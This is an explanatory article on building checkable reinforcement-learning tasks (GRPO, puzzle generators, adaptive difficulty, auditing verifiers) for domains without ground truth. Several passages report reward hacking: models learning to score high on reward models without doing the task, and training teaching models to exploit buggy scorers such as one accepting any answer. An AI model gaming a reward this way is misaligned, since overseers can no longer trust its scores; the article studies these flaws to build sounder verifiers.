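# Manufacturing Verifiable Training Tasks for Domains Without Ground Truth

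## What a checkable task is, and which domains lack one

Large language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Later stages of training make the model useful to people. One of the most productive is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. RLVR has worked best in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a number with a stored answer or run code against tests. No such program exists for most of the work people would like a model to do well, such as diagnosing a patient or writing a short story. Researchers have therefore begun to build checkable tasks out of puzzles or ordinary text and train models on them, hoping that the models also get better at the work no program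 can check.

### From prompt to reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pre-trained model into an assistant. Before it, a common practice was to train a second network, called a reward model, on human preferences between answers and use its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed number (10 in its runs) if the response to a prompt is correct and 0 otherwise. It kept the rest of the objective, including a penalty that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The training set held only 29,946 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as a word limit.

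In each round of training, the trainer picks a prompt and the model writes several complete responses to it, called rollouts, sampling at random so that they differ. A rollout usually contains a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, followed by the answer. A verifier, the program that decides whether an answer earns reward, extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more probable.

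The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of 10,400 steps, its model R1-Zero generated 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The model had to put mathematical answers in a fixed format so that a rule could find them, and a compiler ran its programs against test cases. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these reasoning tasks because it had found that, in long runs, the model being trained learns to get high scores from the reward model without doing the task (reward hacking).

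A verifier can check a solution without a stored answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir et al., 2026) defines a task as a question plus a verifier, rather than a question plus an answer, because many problems have several valid solutions. Its example is Sudoku, where filling the grid can be hard but checking a filled grid takes only a few lines of code.

### What the optimiser does with the rewards

Most of the work in this field uses one update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without that network and scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. (In its original form it took 64 rollouts per question and got their rewards from a learned reward model, so GRPO and RLVR are separate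 ideas that happen to fit together well.) If a group of *G* rollouts receives rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it down.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Two large pushes upward balance six small pushes downward. The rarer the success, the harder the push towards it:

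| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | none | – | 0 |

Besides serving as a divisor, the standard deviation in the last column also scales the model's update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average correct rollout and the average wrong one, both treated as directions in parameter space. The proof leaves out some stabilising terms used in real training. Within those limits, an evenly split group moves the model most, and a unanimous group does not move it at all.

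This is because, when all eight rollouts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens when all eight fail, even if the problem is excellent, because the model has no successful rollout to learn from.

### How often a group is mixed

If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains both a success and a failure is

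$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With *G* = 8 and *p* = 0.5, a group is mixed about 99% of the time. With *p* = 0.01 the figure is about 8%, so more than nine groups in ten give no training signal. Larger groups help, but even a group of 64 is mixed only about 47% of the time at *p* = 0.01. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts before both outcomes have appeared as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at *p* = 0.5 and about 100 at *p* = 0.01.

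Real collections of problems contain many at both extremes. Big-Math has 215,608 mathematics problems, each with the measured solve rate of one small model (Llama-3.1-8B). From these rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous. About 11% of the problems had solve rates of exactly 0 or 1 over 64 tries, and for those no group size would help. These figures describe a fixed model. Training increases the share of unanimous groups, because the model stops failing on problems it has mastered. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run on 6,000 toy prompts, that share climbed towards 100% as training went on.

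One remedy, used in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. This filter was the last of several techniques added to a plain GRPO run, and the AIME score rose from 42 to 50 when it was added, though a cumulative comparison cannot isolate what the filter contributes alone. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the filter is most likely to discard the hardest problems, which narrows training to problems of middling difficulty.

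A checkable task's usefulness depends on the model and its stage of training. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) calls a task an effective example if the model's rollouts on it include both successes and failures. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 checkable tasks, only about a quarter of those tasks were still effective. A second reason to manufacture tasks, then, is that a model can use up the existing problems even in mathematics and code, which have verifiers.

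### Three ways to lack ground truth

"No ground truth" describes three situations, and manufactured tasks can help more in some than in others.

Some tasks, such as writing a short story, have indefinitely many good responses and no fact that settles which is best. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in such work as a hidden quality, a function of the prompt and the response for which nobody has a verifier. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had to treat creative writing separately for this reason. A reward model judged each response without a reference answer.

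In other cases a right answer exists, but checking it takes a lot of work. A long mathematical proof is either valid or not, but a grader has to check the steps because the question already states the conclusion. Likewise, a diagnosis is right or wrong, but confirming it may take further tests and a specialist's time. Lu and colleagues note that builders of RLVR datasets typically discard both theorem proving and diagnostic reasoning. Quick partial checks are often available, but *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that failing a check is reliable evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing every check does not certify that it is right. A program can pass all the public tests and still contain a bug, and a naive reward would give it full credit.

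Finally, the answer may be known, and even easy to state, but not recorded in a form a program can use. One textbook question in Lu and colleagues' material asks what reactions take place when ammonia solution is mixed with copper sulfate, giving a dark blue solution and a precipitate. The book answers in prose and three balanced equations, which a standard mathematics verifier cannot compare with a student's answer. Programming problems can also lack a usable check. rStar-Coder generated 1,656,000 synthetic problems but obtained test cases for only 380,000. Sometimes a simple rewrite of the question fixes this. DAPO used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. An answer of (1 + √5)/2 would become 8, which any program can check.

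These situations describe individual questions, and a single field can contain more than one. Medicine contains all three: a standard drug dose stated in a handbook paragraph, a diagnosis that takes weeks to confirm, and the question of how to tell a family bad news. The situation affects what a substitute task can do. Where the answer exists but went unrecorded, a manufactured task can recover it. A proof or a diagnosis needs a less direct substitute, a question that is easier to check and whose answer gives evidence about the original question. For a story, there is no answer to recover, so the checkable task has to stand in for a quality it does not measure.

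### How to make a task that a program can check

Another response to the problem is to keep the open-ended task and score the output with a learned preference model or with a language model that grades against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this approach. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies reward hacking and imprecise judges as the approach's weak points.

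Manufacturing a task instead means changing the question until a program can mark the answer. In these tasks, the trainer shows the model a context, withholds an answer, and checks the model's response against it. For a Sudoku, the program checks the response against the rules, so the trainer doesn't need a particular completed grid. Methods differ mainly in where the answer comes from.

A program can compute a task's answer, and the answer key is then as reliable as the code. One task from He and colleagues shows a grid of random digits and asks for the corner-to-corner path with the smallest sum, and a short routine computes that sum. Reasoning Gym, a library of puzzle generators, works the same way.

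An answer key can also come from a document. A language model uses a passage to write a question with a short answer or, as in Golden Goose, removes a few important steps from the passage and writes a multiple-choice question about what belongs in the gap. The key is only as reliable as the document and the model that processed it.

The answer can also come from the text itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) show a model the beginning of a passage, let it reason, and reward it for predicting the next token. Any text can be used, because nobody has to write a question. The next token is certain to be what the author wrote, but it may not be the only right answer. In the paper's example, the next word after "Electric force grows with charge" is "size", so a model that answered "magnitude" would earn no reward even though its physics was right.

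Whatever the source, the result is a proxy task, a checkable task used to train a model in the hope of improving its performance in a target domain such as medical reasoning or fiction. The proxy task can differ greatly from the target domain. *From RLVR to RLSVR* turns writing and summarisation into a game in which the program secretly makes one player a spy and the players vote on who it is. Because the program assigns the spy, it can score the votes exactly, but it never scores the quality of the summaries. Improvement in the target domain has to come by transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training.

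Training on a checkable proxy task does not always improve a model's performance on other tasks. The Tulu 3 paper reports that RLVR raised scores on the kinds of problem it trained on, but did not always raise the average across all evaluations. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards, became very good at competition mathematics but remained limited in writing and open-domain question answering. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers with a reference system's, it won 24.7% of comparisons. The final R1, whose training added supervised examples (including writing) and a preference-based reward, won 87.6%. Part of that gap reflects presentation rather than the quality of reasoning, because R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek's list of open problems includes the difficulty of constructing a dependable reward for tasks such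 as writing.

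## Puzzle generators and their checkers

Puzzles are the easiest checkable tasks to manufacture, because a program can write the problem and a program can mark the answer. An environment packages these programs with a prompt. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand and define each one as

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$$

*I* is the input template, a prompt with blanks in it. 𝒫 is the problem generator, a program that randomly samples parameters *p* for a given difficulty level *d* (procedural generation). *R* is the verifier, which turns a response into a reward. The parameters fill in the blanks to produce the prompt *I*ₚ, and they also fix the verifier for that problem, *R*ₚ. In the sorting environment, *p* is a list of about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, so the model sorts 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20.

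The random values depend on a seed, a starting number for the random-number generator. The same seed always gives the same puzzle, and a trainer can generate a million new puzzles by changing only the seed.

### One Countdown problem from seed to reward

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the generator uses the seed to pick the numbers 21, 4, 1 and 24 and the target 8, and the rules require the player to use each number exactly once. The template turns these values into an English request. Oumi, an open-source training library, has a template that describes an assistant that reasons before it answers, then asks for an equation that equals the target.

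The answer key for a Countdown problem needs only the numbers and the target, because more than one expression can be correct. In one problem, the numbers are 24, 21, 4 and 1, and the target is 8. The verifier extracts the final expression from each response, checks that it contains the right four numbers, and evaluates it. Both 24 − 21 + 4 + 1 and (24 − 21 − 1) × 4 equal 8, so each receives a reward of 1. The expression 24 ÷ (4 − 1) also equals 8 but leaves out the 21, so it receives 0. If the verifier compared each response with a single stored solution, it would mark at least one of the two correct answers wrong.

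A checker can give the wrong result if it fails to extract the expression from the response. Oumi's Countdown checker searches only the last line of the response for the tags around the answer, so a model that finds a correct expression and then adds a remark on a new line gets no credit.

Countdown's reward here is 1 or 0, but *R* can return other values. In one of Zeng and colleagues' environments, the model must find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. If the route has *N* points and *x* of its *N* − 1 steps follow real connections, the reward is (*x*/(*N* − 1))⁵. With five points and one bad step, that is (3/4)⁵, or about 0.24. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which no rollout fully succeeds, because some failures score higher than others.

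### Solving the instance or planting the answer

A generator that picks numbers and a target independently will sometimes produce an impossible problem. It can run a solver on every instance and discard those it can't solve, or it can guarantee a solution by first combining the numbers at random (24 − 21 = 3, 3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 1 = 8) and then using the result as the target.

For Countdown, planting is much cheaper. A solver that tries every expression using all *n* numbers faces

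$$n! \times C_{n-1} \times 4^{\,n-1}$$

candidates, where *n*! counts the orders of the numbers, the Catalan number *C*ₙ₋₁ counts the ways to place brackets, and 4ⁿ⁻¹ counts the choices of operation. That makes 7,680 candidates for four numbers and about 31 million for six. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, allow up to nine numbers in their hard setting, which gives about 34 trillion. Many of these are duplicates, and a sensible search skips most of them, but checking a nine-number answer takes only eight operations.

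Sometimes running a solver takes little compute, so the environment can use one to get the answer. Zeng and colleagues adapted many environments from programming competitions, where contestants write code to solve a problem. In the adapted version, the model has to find the answer by reasoning, while the environment runs the code. Checking is no easier than solving in these cases, but the environment can execute programs and the model cannot. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for visual puzzles. In its simplest angle problem, the generator picks two angles of a triangle, say 55° and 70°, computes the third as 180° − 55° − 70° = 55°, and only then renders the picture with an *x* in the third corner, so the verifier never has to interpret the image.

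A solver also catches impossible puzzles when a language model writes them. *AutoLogi* (2025) tested model-written logic puzzles with exhaustive search and found that 23% of the first 139 in Chinese had no solution, compared with 11% in English. When the model added constraints to make puzzles harder, about 30% of the additions made the puzzle unsolvable.

Planting is most useful where solving is hard and checking is easy. For integration, Zeng and colleagues build a random function, differentiate it with a symbolic algebra package, and show the model the derivative. If the function is *x*² sin *x*, the model is given 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x* and has to find an antiderivative. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative, so the environment never integrates anything. If the generator had started with a random function to integrate, the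 answer might have had no formula in elementary functions. In the route-finding environment, the generator similarly plants a route by shuffling the points and connecting them in that order, then adds random extra connections. Finding such a route in a large network can take an impractical amount of search, but checking one means looking up each step.

A planted solution proves that a problem has an answer, but not that it has only one. The extra connections may create other routes, and *x*² sin *x* + 5 has the same derivative as *x*² sin *x*. A 4 × 4 Sudoku in Stojanovski and colleagues' paper has a completed grid whose first two rows are 4 2 1 3 and 1 3 4 2. With the 4 in the top left corner shown, the puzzle has exactly one solution. If the generator had hidden that 4 too, a player could swap the 4s and 1s in the first and third columns of those rows and get a second valid solution.

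Zeng and colleagues therefore check a Sudoku answer against the rules and ignore the planted grid. Alternatively, a generator can keep only instances with a unique answer or state a tie-breaking rule in the prompt. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) identifies ten generators in SynLogic, another puzzle collection, that construct a valid solution but do not establish that it is unique. This does no harm if the verifier accepts every valid solution, but it matters when training treats the stored solution as the only right answer, as supervised fine-tuning does.

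### What Reasoning Gym contains

Reasoning Gym packages more than 100 such generators and their verifiers. Its paper sorts them into ten categories:

| Category | Generators | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 32 | List a matrix's entries in spiral order |
| Games | 18 | Solve a Sudoku or a Countdown problem |
| Cognition | 14 | Read a word drawn in keyboard characters |
| Arithmetic | 11 | Factorise a number into primes |
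| Logic | 7 | Work out which speakers are lying |
| Algebra | 6 | Subtract two complex numbers |
| Graphs | 6 | Find the shortest path through a grid |
| Geometry | 4 | Find where a triangle's altitudes meet |
| Code | 2 | Work out what a short program prints |
| Induction | 2 | Continue a number sequence |

In the *reasoning gym* package, each problem includes the name of its generator. A trainer uses that name to look up the task's scoring function, then uses it to score the model's response.

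Stojanovski and colleagues followed three design principles. Every task must be automatically verifiable, without human judgement. Tasks should have large solution spaces, to reward general strategies and make reward hacking harder. Parameters should control the difficulty of the problems.

The library meets the second principle unevenly. A logic puzzle with two speakers has only four possible answers, and one of the algorithmic tasks asks for "True" or "False". A model that guesses on a true-or-false question will almost always produce a group of rollouts with both right and wrong answers, so the question counts as an effective example even though GRPO reinforces rollouts that were correct only by luck.

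The generators have three kinds of parameter. Difficulty parameters set quantities such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word. Structural parameters change the form of the problem, such as the depth of a proof or the type of constraint. Stylistic parameters change the wording but not the difficulty. In one liar puzzle from the paper, the truth-tellers are "sages" and the liars "fools", and another seed can give them other titles and names without changing the logic.

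New numbers and names make memorising individual answers useless, but a model can still memorise a method. Once it has learned to subtract two angles from 180°, a thousand new triangles will not teach it anything else. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the procedural approach eliminates concerns about memorisation. Higher levels of the angle environment help by adding further steps of deduction. Sileo and colleagues vary the rules as well as the instance. Their planning generator creates new actions with new preconditions and effects, where a simpler one would keep rearranging the same stack of blocks.

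### How much harder the hard settings are

Stojanovski and colleagues gave each generator an easy and a hard configuration and tested the leading models of early 2025. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%. Models without special training in reasoning did worse, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 41.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3%.

The scores on the easy settings were much higher. The paper reports these drops from easy to hard:

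| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −71.9% | −61.8% |
| Graphs | −33.8% | −29.6% |
| Geometry | −33.1% | −11.8% |
| Algorithms | −25.6% | −27.9% |

Stojanovski and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of shallow competence, and suggest that the models may apply solution templates where they need robust strategies. The measurements don't show whether this is right, because many of the hard settings mainly make the problem longer. In the spiral task, the easy matrices have at most 10 rows and 10 columns, while the hard ones have 25 to 50 of each. A model that understood the task perfectly and copied each entry correctly 99.9% of the time would get about 90% of the 10-by-10 matrices entirely right, but only about 8% of the 50-by-50 ones.

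The code category contains only two generators, so its large drop is weak evidence about programming in general. The difficulty settings are also uneven. The hard version of 4 × 4 Sudoku hides 6 to 10 cells, fewer than the 8 to 12 hidden in the easy version, and full-size Sudoku has the same range in both. Measuring a model's pass rate is a better way to establish that a level is harder. Yang and colleagues ran a small vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-4B) on all 520 of their environments, and its average pass rate fell from 72.8% at level 0 to 41.3% at level 9.

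The models in the Reasoning Gym study are several generations old. Sileo and colleagues tested a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but on their own collection of 50 generators, so the scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones. With extended reasoning, it averaged at least 0.90 out of 1 on 18 tasks and below 0.75 on another 18. On the 18 high-scoring tasks, it averaged only 0.61 in its quick-answer mode. V4 Pro, a much larger model, averaged 0.62 in that mode, so extended reasoning helped far more than larger size on these puzzles. The test capped each output at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

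### What a correct answer certifies

A passing answer satisfies the rules that the verifier implements. In the liar puzzle, the check confirms that an assignment of sages and fools fits the statements, given that sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. It has no bearing on how to judge a real witness. The verifier checks only the final answer, not the chain of thought, so a model that reaches the right answer through a mistaken argument still receives the full reward.

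Even the narrower guarantee depends on the prompt, the answer key and the scoring code all describing the same problem. Stojanovski and colleagues' paper contains a small mismatch of this kind. Its example of a shortest-path task calls for a sequence of directions, but the last sentence of the task calls for the *length* of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", while a model that followed the last sentence would answer 3.

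### Errors found by auditing the code

Sileo and colleagues did the most extensive published audit of puzzle generators. They had language models read the source code, prompts, answer keys and scorers. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, try the easiest instances, reasoning that when a capable model fails an easy problem, the problem itself is often faulty. A stronger model and then human reviewers examined the suspicious cases. The audit confirmed serious defects that affect the default settings in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators.

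Some defects put wrong answers in the answer key. SynLogic's version of Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between cells, fills the grid first and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. Each sign has an even chance of being wrong, so with the default four signs, only one key in sixteen should satisfy its own puzzle. Reasoning Gym's syllogism checker omits one of the classical rules of validity, so it labels some fallacies as valid. One fallacy of this type is "All cats are animals; all dogs are animals; therefore all cats are dogs." A generator for the board game Go sets up a move that captures stones and then adds a random stone as a decoy. It checks that the move is still legal but not that it still captures anything.

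Other defects are in the scoring. In one Reasoning Gym task, the model must predict whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, will stop changing. The scorer converts the text of the response and the reference answer to truth values, but Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False". Every non-empty response therefore matches the reference answer and gets full marks.

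Under GRPO, a scorer that wrongly accepts only some answers is more dangerous than one that accepts every answer. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, but when scores differ, training reinforces the higher-scoring answers. For example, Reasoning Gym's box-moving task requires efficient plans without conflicts between robots, yet its scorer skips illegal actions and measures only how many boxes reach their goal, so a plan that breaks the task's requirements can outscore one that meets them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues more generally that training teaches a model to exploit a verifier's bug, whereas random noise gives it no consistent behaviour to learn.

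The figure of 13 out of 105 counts tasks with a material defect, not individual faulty problems, and some defects affect only a fraction of a generator's output. Sileo and colleagues were auditing competitors of their own library, without blinding, and they say that their results do not rank the collections. They also found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own generators when they first reviewed them. However, the specific errors can be reproduced from the code, and they show that a procedurally generated answer can be wrong.

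### Correct answers that a checker rejects

A verifier can also fail by being too strict. *TinyV* (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and had language models mark them again, which judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. Most of these were wrongly rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. The percentage is an estimate, since the language models can also make mistakes, and it comes from mathematics datasets, where the same answer can take many forms. A puzzle prompt can specify the answer's form more tightly. Zeng and colleagues also use the reward to teach the required form. Their Sudoku verifier gives −1 for a grid it cannot read, 0 for a readable but wrong grid, and +1 for a correct one.

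*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to prove such errors without a second judge. The tester takes an answer known to be correct and rewrites it in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If the verifier rejects the new form, it has made a mistake. If the tester instead changes the answer's meaning and the verifier still accepts it, the verifier has made the opposite mistake.

Simpler tests are possible before training starts. Yang and colleagues gave each of their verifiers the correct answer and a fixed wrong one, checked for blank images and missing fields, and rewrote the 18 environments that fell short of the top grade. Testing a wrong answer would have exposed the flaw in the Game of Life scorer, but not the one in the syllogism checker, which accepts the answer in its key and rejects the alternative even though the key is wrong. Finding that error requires a person or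 another program to solve the problem independently.

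## Adjusting difficulty and multiplying environments

A puzzle generator never runs out of problems, but a model can stop learning from them. If a trainer fixes the sorting environment at levels 0 and 1, where every list has three numbers, the model soon sorts every list correctly. It then learns nothing, because all the answers in each group are correct. If the fixed range is very wide, a small model fails at most of the problems, because the environment's formula gives lists of about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100.

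Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on both ranges. On levels 0 to 1, the share of effective examples fell to zero and learning stalled. On levels 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but was so low that most of the computing power went to problems that taught the model nothing.

### A range of levels that follows the model

Their method, RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), keeps a separate range of difficulty levels for each environment, from a lowest level ℓ to a highest level *h*. Both start at 0. For each training problem, the trainer does the following:

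1. It picks one environment at random, with equal chances.
2. It picks a level *d* at random between that environment's ℓ and *h*.
3. It runs the generator at level *d* to get a problem and its verifier.
4. It samples 16 rollouts from the model and scores them.
5. If *d* equals *h*, it adds the results to two counters for that environment: *a* for correct rollouts and *b* for all rollouts.

After each model update, the trainer checks the counters. Once *b* has reached 128, which takes eight problems, it computes the accuracy *a*/*b*. If the accuracy is at least 0.9, it raises *h* by one. Either way, it then resets the counters to zero. A range can hold at most four levels, so from level 4 onwards ℓ rises together with *h*.

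For example, if the range for sorting is 2 to 5 and 118 of 128 rollouts at level 5 are correct (92%), the range becomes 3 to 6. With 110 correct (86%), the range would stay at 2 to 5 and the count would restart. If every problem at the top level had a 90% solve rate, a group of 16 rollouts would still contain both correct and incorrect answers about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ − 0.1¹⁶), so the range moves up well before the top level stops being useful.

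This works only if the harder levels build on the easier ones. Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that a model that can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any six numbers can also sort any five.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use a controller that can also make problems easier. RLVE's range only ever moves up, so it cannot react if the model gets worse at something it had learned. SCALER updates a continuous difficulty score after each step:

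$$d_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(d_t + \beta(\text{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\big)$$

Here acc is the model's latest accuracy in that environment, τ is the target accuracy, β sets the step size, and "clip" keeps the score between 0 and the top level *D*. With a target of 0.5 and β = 1, an accuracy of 0.8 would raise a score of 2.0 to 2.3. If the next batch had ten problems from that environment, seven would be at level 2 and three at level 3.

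SCALER also changes which environments it uses. It trains on 64 at a time and replaces one when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, or when, for five steps in a row, the model has either scored zero or stayed at the top difficulty level. The replaced environment returns to the pool because the model may be able to learn from it later.

Stojanovski and colleagues tried a simpler curriculum when training a 3-billion-parameter model to spell words backwards. They started with three-letter words and increased the length whenever the model's performance over 20 steps passed 70%. The model learned faster than one that saw all lengths from the start, and its final performance was better even on the longest words.

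### How much the adaptive range helps

Zeng and colleagues compared RLVE with three fixed difficulty ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100), training Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and on multiplication. They tested each model on 4,000 new problems from its training environment, spread over levels 0 to 19. The fixed range of 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because it almost exactly matched the test. RLVE still did about as well as that range or better, and it had the highest share of effective examples.

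With one environment, a researcher could find a good fixed difficulty range by trial and error. This gets much harder with hundreds of environments, because "level 5" means something different in each. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, the top levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. For all four models, RLVE did better than training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment.

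That comparison probably overstates RLVE's advantage. No environment had passed level 12 under the adaptive method, so 8 of the 21 levels in the fixed range were harder than any the models had reached. A fixed range of 0 to 6, for example, would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment does support the narrower claim that using one wide range for every environment wastes a lot of training.

### From one environment to four hundred

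A single generator can produce unlimited problems, but Zeng and colleagues found that training on more environments still raised the test scores of all four models they used. They trained each model on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with the same set-up. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Base and three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and two that had already been through reinforcement learning. The test had 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none of the models had trained on.

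Some of these unseen environments closely resemble the training ones. For example, the test set includes CountdownClose, and the 256 training environments include CountdownEqual. A larger collection is more likely to contain a puzzle similar to any given test puzzle, so the result is weaker evidence about general reasoning than about this family of puzzles.

Outside benchmarks give a better test. Zeng and colleagues trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small model that had already used up most of its 136,000 checkable tasks, on all 400 environments. They measured its average performance on six benchmarks: four in mathematics, one in programming and one in logical reasoning. About 1,100 hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips raised the average by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old tasks took 3,600 hours and raised it by 0.49 points.

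The old tasks were nearly exhausted, so almost any fresh data might have beaten them. A second comparison partly addresses this concern. The team started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had never had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and trained one copy with RLVE and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems, so both sources were new to reinforcement learning on this model. RLVE scored about 2 points higher on the six-benchmark average. The two were roughly level on the AIME competition problems, and RLVE led on the programming and logic benchmarks, which DeepMath-103K was not designed to improve.

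DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues describe their approach as far more cost-efficient, but the comparison excludes the labour of writing 400 environments by hand.

### Having a language model write the environments

Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write the environments. The models often produced ambiguous prompts, unreliable generators, or verifiers that broke on unexpected answers. They also had trouble inventing problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The team decided writing the environments by hand was worth the effort.

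ReSyn, a pipeline by He and colleagues, automates the creation of environments by generating far more than are needed and discarding many. It starts from about 100 short topic keywords, such as "path finding" or "truth table", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes eight Python environments for each.

The same model then reviews the code. An environment passes only if its verifier can check answers without a stored solution, or if the problem is much easier for a program than for someone working by hand. A further review checks sample questions for missing information and loopholes. If an environment fails, Claude gets one chance to repair it, and the pipeline discards it if it fails again.

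Finally, Claude tries to solve problems at five difficulty levels. The pipeline keeps an environment only if the solve rate falls significantly as the level rises. It kept 418 of roughly 800 environments.

The difficulty test would catch some of the bugs found in hand-written libraries. A scorer that accepts every answer produces a solve rate near 100% at all levels, so the pipeline would remove it. The test is less likely to catch a scorer with one wrong rule, because harder problems can still get lower scores. And since one model writes, reviews and solves the problems, a misunderstanding introduced in writing can go undetected in the later stages.

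He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 problems from the surviving environments. Its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks. It also rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, although none of the training data came from mathematics benchmarks. The score rose from 11.2% to 14.3% on a much harder successor to BBH, where always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%.

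The BBH result needs some caution because the keywords steered the training towards the topics on the test. The team got many of the keywords by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task and asking for related topics. They argue that keywords of one or two words are unlikely to leak test answers, which seems right.

An ablation compared three ways of getting the reward. BBH scores were 75.2% when Claude wrote a verifier, 74.9% when it wrote code to compute a reference answer, and 68.8% when it worked out the reference answer in prose. Most of the benefit on BBH seems to come from running code at all, since the first two scores differ by only 0.3 points. He et al. instead emphasise that checking an answer is easier than finding one. On the harder benchmark, the three versions scored within half a point of each other.

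### The same number of problems from fewer environments

He and colleagues also separated the number of environments from the amount of data. They held the total at about 16,000 problems and varied how many environments those problems came from:

| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.19% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.85% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.20% |

The team concludes that a large collection of tasks is crucial. The 400-environment model is clearly the best of the three, but going from 25 environments to 100 made the score slightly worse. The team drew each smaller set at random, so chance may explain the drop, and three data points are too few to establish a smooth trend. Training on only 25 environments raised the score 5.3 points over the untrained model, more than half of the 9.3-point gain from 400.

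Results for agents that use software tools are similar, but the effects are smaller. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compares training on 10 simulated environments with training on 80, using 3,000 recorded examples each time, and finds a modest gain from using 80. The models in this comparison learned by imitating a stronger model, not from rewards. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns as its collection grew from 50 environments to 75 and then 85, though the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

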